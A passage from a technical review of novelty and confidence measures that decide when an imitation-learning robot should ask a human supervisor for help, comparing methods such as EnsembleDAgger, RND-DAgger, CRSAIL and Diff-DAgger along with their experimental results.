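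Menda and colleagues recognise this problem. They call places like the bridge "bottleneck" states and say future work should relax "the conflation of safety and familiarity". They also point out that the doubt rule alone permits an error of any size in a sufficiently familiar state. The discrepancy rule would catch such an error on the bridge, but only if a supervisor supplies an action at every step.

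Another assumption that matters for the doubt rule is that the supervisor mostly acts one way in each state. This rules out cases where the human passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the ensemble members would all predict driving straight into it.

### A threshold learned from human interventions

In EnsembleDAgger, the designer chooses χ. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) shows how to learn such a threshold from a human driver. The human watches while the policy drives, takes the wheel whenever the car gets into danger, and returns control once the car is safe. The algorithm adds the human's recoveries to the training data.

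At every takeover, the system also records the ensemble's doubt, which combines the variances of its two outputs, steering and speed. If the variances are 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, because the policy by then is closest to the final policy.

Kelly and colleagues used the doubt to predict where the finished policy would do badly, not to control anything during training. In a simulator, the car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They started the car either in states where the doubt was below the threshold, which the method judges safe, or in states where the doubt was above it.

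| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The collision rate was 12 times as high outside the region judged safe, and the rate of road departures 20 times as high.

The researchers limited the range of starting positions, headings and speeds so that the high-doubt group wouldn't consist of absurdly dangerous states. Still, the positions extended 6 m either side of the median, and each lane was 3 m wide. If the median is the line between the lanes, half of that range is off the road. Doubt would probably be high there and the policy would probably do badly, but the car could have detected such starts from its position alone. If they account for some of the gap in the table, the gap is weaker evidence that the doubt measure is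 useful.

They also tested whether the threshold could separate free road from space that was off the road or occupied by another car. Across 40 random layouts, it did nearly as well as the best threshold they could have picked. The safety margin explains this result, because nobody demonstrates driving through a parked car, so the space it occupies is novel. However, in the example they mapped, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe.

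Using this threshold to decide when a robot should ask creates a further problem. The threshold is an average, so unless the doubt was identical at every takeover, some of the takeovers used to calculate it happened at a lower doubt. In those cases the human saw danger, but the robot would have carried on without asking.

### Novel roads and crashes

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of models to estimate how likely a human would be to follow a given path through a scene. The variance of the models' log-likelihoods for the car's planned path measures how much they disagree. If it exceeds a threshold, the car queries the driver and learns from the answer.

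The models trained in one simulated town and then drove on kinds of road the town didn't have, such as roundabouts, hills and turns at odd angles. For each method, the researchers collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked at the score four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the rating from a single model was not. On the hardest roads, the success rate rose as the car received more demonstrations, up to three.

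Filos and colleagues describe using the ensemble's variance as a way to identify novel scenes, but they measured whether it predicted crashes. Every test road was of a new kind, so the experiment can't show whether the variance reflected the road's novelty or something more specific about the danger ahead.

### Ensembles of large robot policies

Disagreement is harder to measure with many recent robot policies. They generate an action by refining random numbers step by step, so even a single policy may give two different actions in the same state. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) trains several such policies on the same data, controls the robot with the average of their actions, and treats a large spread as a sign that the state is out of distribution. This is reasonable if the supervisor has one way of doing the task. But if the supervisor has two, policies that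 have learned exactly the same thing may still pick different ones. The spread then reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the average may be an action that no supervisor would take.

Römer and colleagues avoid this by comparing how the members generate their actions. Their method is for policies trained by *flow matching*, in which the network supplies a velocity that moves the random numbers a little closer to an action at each of, say, ten steps. The method follows the path that one member takes and compares both members' velocities at the same points along it. Members that have learned the same thing will have the same velocities, whichever action the path leads to. Under certain regularity conditions, they prove that

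D(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds

Here s runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (a finished action), x_s is the point that the first member's path has reached, and u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Its average over all pairs of members is approximately an upper limit on the epistemic uncertainty in the entropy formula above.

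They tested ensembles of two on ten simulated household tasks to see whether the policy failed more often at tasks with more disagreement. They ranked the tasks by disagreement and by failure rate, then scored how well the two rankings matched, with 1 being a perfect match. For three policies, the velocity method scored 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44, while the plain distance between sampled actions scored 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12.

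The same researchers also compared their score with two novelty detectors trained on the same data. In runs where the policy succeeded, including many with changed scenes, their score raised no alarm 81% of the time, against 58% and 54% for the novelty detectors. The two ensemble members must have agreed in many new scenes that the policy could handle, so their disagreement did not measure novelty alone.

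The main drawback of an ensemble is the extra computation. On a real robot, two members gave a balanced accuracy of 73% (the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly), and each action took 1.53 times as long to compute. Four members reached 78%, but took 2.48 times as long. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes comparing slightly altered copies of a single model instead. When Römer and colleagues added random noise to one policy's weights instead of training a second policy, balanced accuracy fell only to 68%.

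Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, question whether the ensemble is needed. They repeated the test on the ten household tasks with one of the three policies, and velocity disagreement gave 0.75. A score of how well the training data cover a state, computed from a single policy, gave 0.77. Counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82.

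Across tasks, the ensemble predicted failure no better than counting demonstrations, which is about the crudest novelty measure there is. The test was easy for counting, because the policy started with demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed at the other seven. Within a task, the ensemble was barely informative. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, Keller and colleagues took pairs of starting positions from the same task and checked whether the one more prone to failure had the higher score. Velocity disagreement was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, and their two coverage scores were right 57% and 61% of the time. No score could have done very well, since repeated runs from the same starting position often ended differently.

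They also reworded the instructions, and disagreement was higher with a strong paraphrase than with the original wording in about 95% of comparisons. A paraphrase may confuse the policy, but it doesn't change what the robot should do, so at least part of the ensemble's signal is a response to unfamiliar input. This is consistent with the low false-alarm rate that Römer and colleagues found, because a score can rise without reaching the alarm threshold.

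The members may also be too alike. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which ensemble members often converged to similar functions. Römer and colleagues build their ensembles by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, with the data in a different order each time. This saves a lot of computation, but the members may share the pretrained model's errors.

### A posterior over policies

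An ensemble is a handful of the policies that fit the demonstrations. In theory, a learner could consider every candidate policy and weight each one by how well it has predicted the supervisor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into a query rule:

1. The learner starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a *prior* weight. The weights add up to 1.
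2. Whenever the supervisor acts, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The result is the Bayesian *posterior*.
3. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the top ones. A candidate stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top candidate gives, and takes the action with that probability.
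5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it queries the supervisor, who then acts.

With two top candidates and two actions, the rule gives:

| Each candidate's probability of steering left | Learner steers left | Learner steers right | Learner queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% and 60% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

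If the candidates all predict that the supervisor picks a side of the obstacle at random, the learner also picks at random and doesn't ask for help. It asks only to the extent that the candidates disagree, so only epistemic uncertainty leads to queries.

The guarantees need very little from the environment. It can change over time, and the learner never gets a fresh start after a mistake. But the supervisor's true policy must be on the list. If its prior weight is w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it stays among the top candidates forever. The chance of querying also shrinks. Writing θ_t for the probability of a query at step t, and A for the number of available actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

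E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, θ_t goes to zero, although the total number of queries may be infinite. As long as the true policy stays among the top candidates, the learner's action probabilities also converge to the supervisor's. If the environment also responds to an action the same way no matter who takes it, any event that is sufficiently unlikely over a given number of steps when the supervisor acts stays unlikely when the learner acts. This includes disasters that nobody has described to the learner.

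The bounds are extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit on the sum is about 4.8 trillion, so the theorem would allow the learner to query at every step for that many steps. In practice the rule can do far better. In a toy problem, the learner had to imitate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it had about half a million candidate policies. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried an average of 487 times, and no client left. The clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner queried for about 4% of the recommendations.

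The toy problem included the travel agent's true policy in the list of candidate policies. The guarantee requires the supervisor's exact policy to be among the candidates, but unlike the distance-based guarantees, it doesn't need a measure of distance between states or the assumption that nearby states carry similar risks. Cohen and colleagues say that including the exact policy is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person perfectly.

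If the true policy is missing, the candidates can agree and all be wrong, like the parabolas that Burbidge and colleagues fitted to a cubic curve. A list containing only clipped straight lines would produce no query at x = 5, however the learner weighted them. A longer list is more likely to include a candidate that fits the demonstrations but differs from the others in a novel state, which brings the rule closer to novelty detection. Cohen and colleagues suggest a list of all programs that run in linear time, with each extra bit of length halving the prior weight. But if the supervisor's policy takes a 100-bit program, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰, and the theorem would allow constant querying for more than 10¹²⁰ steps. Cohen and colleagues note that starting with a period of demonstrations could raise the weight considerably, if most of the wrong candidates make different predictions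 early on.

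## How is novelty measured for deep networks and camera images?

A designer who uses an ensemble does not have to define a distance between states, which is especially hard to do for camera images. Other methods score the novelty of an image directly. Their results depend heavily on how the robot represents the image, because the representation determines which differences between images affect the score.

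### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

In an image the size of ALVINN's, 30 by 32 pixels, a lane marking might appear as a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 30 pixels tall, on a black road. Each pixel in this example has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The ordinary distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels.

| Change to the image | Distance from the original |
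|---|---|
| The line moves sideways by 1 pixel | 7.7 |
| The line moves sideways by 10 pixels | 7.7 |
| The line disappears | 5.5 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 3.1 |
| A white object of 3 by 3 pixels appears on the road | 3.0 |

A tiny drift gives the same distance as a large one, and losing the marking gives a smaller distance than either. A slight change in the light, such as from a passing cloud, gives the same distance as the small white object, which could be a pedestrian. So no threshold on this distance would make the car ask the supervisor about the pedestrian but not about the cloud.

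SHIV represented each image by the directions of its edges, which change little with brightness, instead of by its raw pixels. Laskey chose this representation by hand, whereas methods that use deep networks usually learn one through training.

### Where to measure novelty

A designer can compute novelty on the raw input, on an encoding of it from a separately trained network, or on the policy's internal features, which are the outputs of one of its later layers.

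| Representation | What it can overlook | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Important objects that change few pixels | Light, shadows, small camera movements |
| Separately learned code | Details that the separate network had no reason to keep | Differences that don't matter for the task |
| The policy's features | Details that didn't help to predict the supervisor's actions | Changes in the features that don't affect the right action |

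Measuring novelty in the policy's own features can avoid unnecessary queries. If the supervisor steered the same way past white walls and brown ones, the policy can drop wall colour from its features, and a repainted wall won't trigger a query. But if no demonstration included a pedestrian, nothing in training made the network keep the details that distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow. The policy may then drive on, and the novelty score may raise no alarm, because it is computed from features that lack those same details.

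Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed this kind of failure in image classifiers. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart. They scored each image's novelty by its distance to the nearest class in feature space. A random dog image scored higher than a random familiar image 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

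They also measured how much of the problem a better score could fix. For several networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from foreign images using the network's features. The classifier had the unfair advantage of learning from examples of the foreign images, but it still couldn't separate the harder sets cleanly, so the features probably lacked some of the necessary information.

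When the information was present, irrelevant features often obscured it. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the distance score's performance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what kind of novelty the robot will meet.

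### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The designer trains it only on images from the demonstrations. The novelty score is the reconstruction error

‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the image and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The code is too short to describe every possible image, so the network learns to encode what the demonstration images have in common and should do badly on images that lack it. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used this score on a robot that navigates by camera. When an image was novel, the robot fell back on a cautious behaviour instead of trusting its learned model.

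A small example shows how the score can go wrong. Suppose each state has two coordinates and the training states lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns to project every state onto that diagonal:

| State | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 0 |

The state (50, 50) is far from every training state, but the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. If the designer limits the outputs to the range from 0 to 1, the autoencoder returns (1, 1) for the same state, and the error is 4,802. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) lists this effect of bounded outputs among the method's critical properties, along with the possibility that infinitely many inputs produce the same output.

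Reconstruction error also depends on how hard an image is to rebuild, so a familiar but cluttered kitchen counter may produce a larger error than a blank wall the robot has never seen. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) object to reconstruction error for this reason in *Diff-DAgger*.

One remedy is to remove irrelevant detail before measuring novelty. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) applies an autoencoder to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a network. This method outperformed earlier ones in the paper's self-driving experiments. Like methods that use the policy's own features, though, it can miss an unfamiliar object that has little effect on the network, because the object will barely show up on the map.

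### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) needs no reconstruction. The designer creates a network with random weights, called the target, and never changes it. A second network, the predictor, learns to copy the target's outputs on the training states. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two:

m(x) = ‖f_target(x) − f_predictor(x)‖²

The target's outputs are meaningless values that serve only to give the predictor something to learn that it can't predict in states it never trained on.

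Suppose the target computes x², the predictor is a straight line, and the training states lie evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, and the squared difference is about 0.007 at x = 0.5 and about 38 at x = 3. But if the target were also a straight line, the predictor would match it exactly and the score would be zero everywhere. Like disagreement in an ensemble, RND detects novelty only if the networks extrapolate differently.

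The score depends on the state alone, so variation in the supervisor's actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side, doesn't affect it.

### RND-DAgger

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, used this score to decide when a supervisor should take control. RND-DAgger works as follows:

1. The supervisor gives some demonstrations, and the algorithm trains a first policy on them.
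2. The policy acts, and the robot computes m(x) at every step.
3. If m(x) exceeds a threshold λ, the supervisor takes over. The algorithm stores the supervisor's actions as new training data.
4. The policy gets control back once the score has stayed at or below λ for W steps in a row. If the score rises above λ in the meantime, the count starts again.
5. When the supervisor has supplied a fixed number of actions, the algorithm retrains the policy and the predictor on all the data and returns to step 2.

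W is the *minimum takeover time*. Without it, the supervisor might steer for a fraction of a second, give up control when the score dips, and have to take over again almost immediately. The researchers chose W = 30 for a racing game and W = 5 for their other two tasks. They set λ to twice the average score on the training data.

In the racing game, a car had to complete a lap with speed bumps, sharp turns and a ramp in front of a pillar. The second task was HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the EnsembleDAgger experiments. In the third, a character had to reach random goals in a 3D maze. The researchers used programs as the supervisor and averaged the results over eight runs.

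The experiments compared RND-DAgger with behavioural cloning, DAgger and two methods that switch control between the policy and the supervisor, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger. EnsembleDAgger used both its doubt rule and its discrepancy rule, along with the same minimum-takeover mechanism as RND-DAgger. The tested version of LazyDAgger compares the policy's action with the supervisor's and uses a stricter threshold for returning control to the policy than for giving it to the supervisor.

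| Method | Race: success | Race: handovers | Runner: reward | Runner: handovers | Maze: success | Maze: handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 88.3% | – | 2,455 | – | 36.7% | – |
| DAgger | 94.0% | – | 2,343 | – | 45.0% | – |
| LazyDAgger | 93.9% | 3,437 | 2,314 | 312 | 57.5% | 1,238 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 | 2,489 | 1,452 | 62.6% | 2,871 |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimum takeover time | 93.5% | 77 | 2,502 | 315 | 70.7% | 2,034 |
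| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 | 2,490 | 708 | 71.7% | 1,214 |

The final policies of RND-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well in the race and the running task. RND-DAgger did clearly better in the maze, but most of its lead disappeared once EnsembleDAgger also had a minimum takeover time.

The minimum takeover time also accounts for much of the reduction in handovers. Removing it from RND-DAgger in the running task raised handovers from 708 to 1,985 but barely changed the reward. Adding it to LazyDAgger in the race cut handovers from 3,437 to 759. EnsembleDAgger had only 77 handovers in the race, but that figure is misleading because the supervisor kept control for whole episodes.

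A round ends only when the supervisor has supplied a fixed number of actions, so a better rule doesn't reduce the training data per round. It can reduce the total number of steps at which the supervisor has to provide an action:

| Method | Race | Runner | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 31,394 | 21,535 | 51,434 |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimum takeover time | 18,216 | 13,474 | 48,125 |
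| RND-DAgger | 16,664 | 11,968 | 16,173 |

At the speed of the maze game, RND-DAgger took 27 minutes of the supervisor's time and EnsembleDAgger took 86. This gap doesn't fairly compare novelty with confidence, because EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule needs the supervisor's action at every step, and the researchers didn't test its doubt rule alone.

Biré and colleagues also used a human supervisor in the racing game to compare RND-DAgger with HG-DAgger, where the human watches and decides when to step in. The policies performed about equally well with a similar amount of data. RND-DAgger took less of the supervisor's time because, between requests, nobody had to watch and the game could run faster. They acknowledge that an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous outside a game.

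None of the three tasks used camera images. The race car's state had 22 numbers, including its position, its speed and the distances to obstacles in seven directions. The researchers leave images to future work and warn of the "noisy TV" problem. If a television in the room keeps changing pictures, each image is new, so the novelty score may stay high even though nothing relevant has changed.

### Distance to the K-th nearest supervisor state

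The most direct way to measure novelty is by the current state's distance from the labelled ones. CRSAIL, the method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025), scores each state by its distance to the K-th nearest state with a supervisor's label, with K = 5. The robot finishes an episode with its own policy, and the supervisor then labels only the states whose score exceeded a threshold R.

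Using the fifth-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest should prevent one stray example from making its surroundings look familiar. A brief mistake can still do so, because demonstrations are sequences and the mistake may span several examples. If a driver drifts to 80 cm from the centre for one second, at five steering decisions a second, that drift supplies five neighbours. In one of their tasks, the researchers found that values of K from 1 to 9 gave similar results, and they suggest that isolated outliers are rare in such data.

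The threshold comes from *conformal calibration*, a way of choosing a cut-off from a sample of scores without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Suppose the robot drives for a while with its first policy and records nine distances, in centimetres:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 30

The designer wants queries in at most 20% of similar states (α = 0.2). The rule is to sort the N scores and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is position 8, so R = 12 cm.

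If a tenth state comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. So there is an 80% chance that its score is among the lowest eight, which means it doesn't exceed 12. The largest score doesn't affect R, which would still be 12 if the 30 were 300.

The calculation requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If the car moved to a town where every distance doubled, three of the nine scores (16, 24 and 60) would exceed 12, so the robot would ask in about a third of states instead of at most a fifth. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that training violates exchangeability anyway, since neighbouring moments in an episode are similar and the policy keeps changing, and they treat the guarantee as an idealised reference.

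Even a valid guarantee would limit only how often the robot asks. It contains no information about errors, so every risky state could be among the 80% that trigger no query.

In CRSAIL, the actual query rate can be far below α. The researchers set α between 0.93 and 0.95, which would mean asking in nearly every state that the first policy visits. The actual rate was much lower because newly labelled states made their surroundings familiar and the improving policy spent more time in well-covered regions. The researchers calibrate R only once so that the query rate can fall as the robot learns. When they recalibrated during training, the robot kept asking at a roughly constant rate, however much it had learned.

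Tests of the method used simulations of a double pendulum, a robot arm that pushes a cylinder, and a one-legged hopping robot. A trained program acted as the supervisor. The table gives each method's total queries as a share of DAgger's, averaged over 25 runs.

| Task | CRSAIL | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Pushing arm | 28.3% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
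| Hopping robot | 36.7% | 86.2% | 27.6% |

With CRSAIL, every run on the pendulum and the arm reached at least 95% of the supervisor's average reward, as did 24 of the 25 runs on the hopper. The hopper is hard for a novelty rule because its supervisor usually makes a few hops and then falls. The demonstrations therefore include states that precede a fall, and these can count as familiar.

Like the SHIV experiments, this study has no baseline that picks states at random or at regular intervals. But it compares CRSAIL with two other selective methods, which makes it better evidence than a comparison with DAgger alone. The researchers say they left out RND-DAgger because it had no public implementation. The states had between 9 and 23 coordinates, so the results don't show that nearest-neighbour distance would work on images, where its usefulness would depend on the features used to measure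 it.

### Density from a flow model

A *normalising flow* is an invertible function f that turns complicated data into simple random noise. Flow matching, which trains the policies that Römer and colleagues studied, can also train a flow on observations. For an observation x, the flow gives a noise vector z = f(x), and the density of x follows from

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

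The second term, called the volume term, corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, scores an observation by the squared length of the noise z. This is easier to compute because it leaves out the volume term. If z has 100 coordinates, a familiar observation should score about 100, usually within 30 either way. A score of 200 would be strong evidence of novelty.

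The observations are features from the robot's cameras and readings such as joint positions. FAIL-Detect raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task, because normal scores may differ between reaching for a towel and folding it. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets this threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α. This limits false alarms in successful runs but not missed failures.

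The researchers compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The flow score was among the three most accurate in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, and RND in 10. Distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, a simpler novelty measure, was among the top three in only 3 of them. The RND score took both the observation and the policy's planned action as input, so it didn't measure only the state's novelty.

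The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages are optimistic because a designer would have to choose a score before knowing which does best.

On the real robot, changed conditions caused the most trouble. The researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores flagged far too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. Calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but those runs must first be collected. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

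They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera features. A detector may therefore make little use of the images it receives.

### Foreign images that look more likely

Deep density models can rate novel images as more likely than familiar ones, even though density seems well suited to measuring novelty. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

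| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind it had trained on. The average gap was about 3,300 bits per image, summed over each image's 3,072 values. Two other types of density model made the same error, and averaging five flows didn't help. However, a flow trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihood to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

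Part of the explanation is that house-number images have about the same average pixel values as the training images but vary less around them, so they lie in the middle of the training data. Suppose a bell curve has 100 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical sample has a squared length of about 100. Data with the same mean but half the standard deviation have a squared length of about 25, so they are closer to the peak and have a higher density, although the bell curve would almost never produce such a point. Nalisnick and colleagues found that making images greyer raised their likelihood. If the same happened with a driving camera, fog could make a road image score as more familiar.

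When they split the density into its two terms, the noise term was slightly lower for the house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term reversed the order. They then built flows whose volume term was the same for every image, so that only the noise term affected the ranking, and the house numbers still came out as more likely. The first result seems to favour FAIL-Detect's score, which omits the volume term, but the second counts against it. FAIL-Detect flags only large values of the squared length, so it would treat an observation with a score of 25 as very familiar.

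There are two replies. The first is that Nalisnick and colleagues computed densities on raw pixels and concluded that their models captured low-level statistics more than content, whereas FAIL-Detect uses features that already describe content. The second is that other researchers have detected foreign images by using a different score or by including outliers in training. But using features doesn't fully solve the problem. When Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the features of ImageNet photographs, deliberately making the fit worse improved the detection of foreign images.

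### A diffusion policy's own training loss

A *diffusion policy* generates an action by starting with random numbers and removing noise step by step. In training, the algorithm adds random noise to a supervisor's action, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy action and the observation. The loss is the squared error of the prediction.

Diff-DAgger reuses this loss as a score:

1. The policy generates an action for the current observation.
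2. The algorithm adds fresh noise to that action many times and has the network predict the noise each time.
3. The average squared error is the score.
4. If the score exceeds, say, 99% of the scores on the training data for a set number of steps in a row (one or two in the experiments), the robot queries the supervisor.

Suppose the human avoids an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left or right. The policy generates 20 degrees right, and the algorithm adds noise of −3, which gives 17. A well-trained network predicts noise of about −3 because 17 is close to 20, so the error is small. The error is also small if the policy picks left. In a state far from the data, the network might predict +7, as if 17 were a noisy version of 10, which gives a squared error of 100.

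This calculation is an estimator-centric measure because it uses the policy's own network and chosen action. It also works as a novelty measure, because its value should be low only where the network trained on similar observations and actions, and its threshold comes from the training data. Unlike a distance to stored states, however, it can be low in a novel state if the network's corrections happen to agree with the action it generated. The policy can then be wrong without any warning, like the confident classifier at (4, 3).

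Lee and colleagues tested whether a query during an episode predicted that the episode would fail. In the pushing task, a robot had to move a T-shaped block into position. The demonstrations came from either a single supervisor or two supervisors, one who preferred to turn the block clockwise and one who preferred to turn it anticlockwise.

| Task | Score | Failing episodes with a query | Successful episodes without one |
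|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, one supervisor | Diffusion loss | 83% | 92% |
| Pushing, one supervisor | Ensemble variance | 100% | 11% |
| Pushing, two supervisors | Diffusion loss | 100% | 52% |
| Pushing, two supervisors | Ensemble variance | 29% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | Diffusion loss | 68% | 82% |
| Plugging in a charger | Ensemble variance | 22% | 27% |

With two supervisors, the ensemble missed 71% of the failures. Its members can choose different directions even in a familiar state, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this disagreement was already high on the training data, which made the threshold too high to detect unfamiliar states.

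They tested each score at only one threshold per task, so some of the differences in the pushing task may reflect how cautious each threshold was. In the charger task, the ensemble did worse on both measures. With camera images, the final policy plugged in the charger in 84% of trials after training with Diff-DAgger, 49% with behavioural cloning and 37% with the ensemble. The study didn't include a state-based novelty measure as a baseline, so it can't show whether RND or a nearest-neighbour distance would have done as well.

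### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that adjusting such scores can't fix them, because none of them measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distance measures whether the network's representation of the input is unusual. Confidence measures how certain the network's choice among known labels is. Density measures how likely the input is under the training distribution, but not whether it is more likely to have come from another one.

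Their example for density uses a single number x. Training data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| x | Density under the training distribution | Density under the foreign distribution, relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 times |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 times |

A density score rates an input at −3 as more novel than one at 2. But if training data and foreign data are equally common, an input at −3 is about 3,000 times as likely to be training data as foreign data.

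This objection matters less for a robot deciding when to ask, because the robot doesn't have to identify which distribution a state came from. Few demonstrations lie near −3, so a query there is a sensible precaution even if the state is a rare one from the training distribution. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish their target from detecting outliers, which can come from sparse parts of the training distribution.

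Their point about missing features applies fully to robots. If a network represents a dog and a cat in the same way, no score computed from that representation can separate them. Making the network larger reduces the problem only slowly. Even the largest network they tested, trained on images from across the internet, had an error of over 5% that no feature-based score could remove.

They raise another objection to epistemic uncertainty, which ensembles estimate. As a model trains on more familiar data, its parameters become more certain, and its uncertainty about foreign inputs can shrink too. They trained a linear layer to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and its epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detecting foreign images as the training set grew. The effect should be strongest in such simple models. Even unlimited data in one region can leave a very flexible network's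 behaviour elsewhere undetermined, so an ensemble of such networks might still disagree there.

A model that never learned what unfamiliar inputs look like can be trained on examples of them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class for everything else, which they filled with cups and skyscrapers. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A robot's designer could likewise collect examples of unfamiliar states, but the robot may then encounter one that looks more like the demonstrations than like anything in the collection.

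## When novelty and confidence disagree, which predicts failure?

A robot can measure both how novel a state is and how confident its policy is there. It should ask for help if novelty is high and confidence is low, and it has no reason to ask if novelty is low and confidence is high. The choice of measure therefore matters only when the two disagree.

Suppose a robot arm has learned to hang mugs on a rack. In every demonstration the mug was white, empty and upright. When the handle pointed away from the robot, the supervisor sometimes reached around the left side and sometimes around the right.

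| Case | Situation | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and sure | A white mug with its handle towards the robot | Success, unless the policy has learned a consistent error, such as gripping too low |
| Familiar and unsure | A white mug with its handle pointing away | Usually success, since either side works, but failure if the policy switches sides halfway |
| Novel and sure | A blue mug, or a white mug full of coffee | Success with the blue mug. The policy hangs the full one as usual and spills the coffee |
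| Novel and unsure | A mug on its side, half under a tea towel | Usually failure |

The blue mug and the full mug can get the same novelty and confidence scores, even though a query would be a false alarm for the blue mug and would prevent a spill with the full one. To find out how often each case ends in failure, researchers have to measure both novelty and confidence on the same behaviour and record what happens.

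### FIPER: an alarm only when both scores are high

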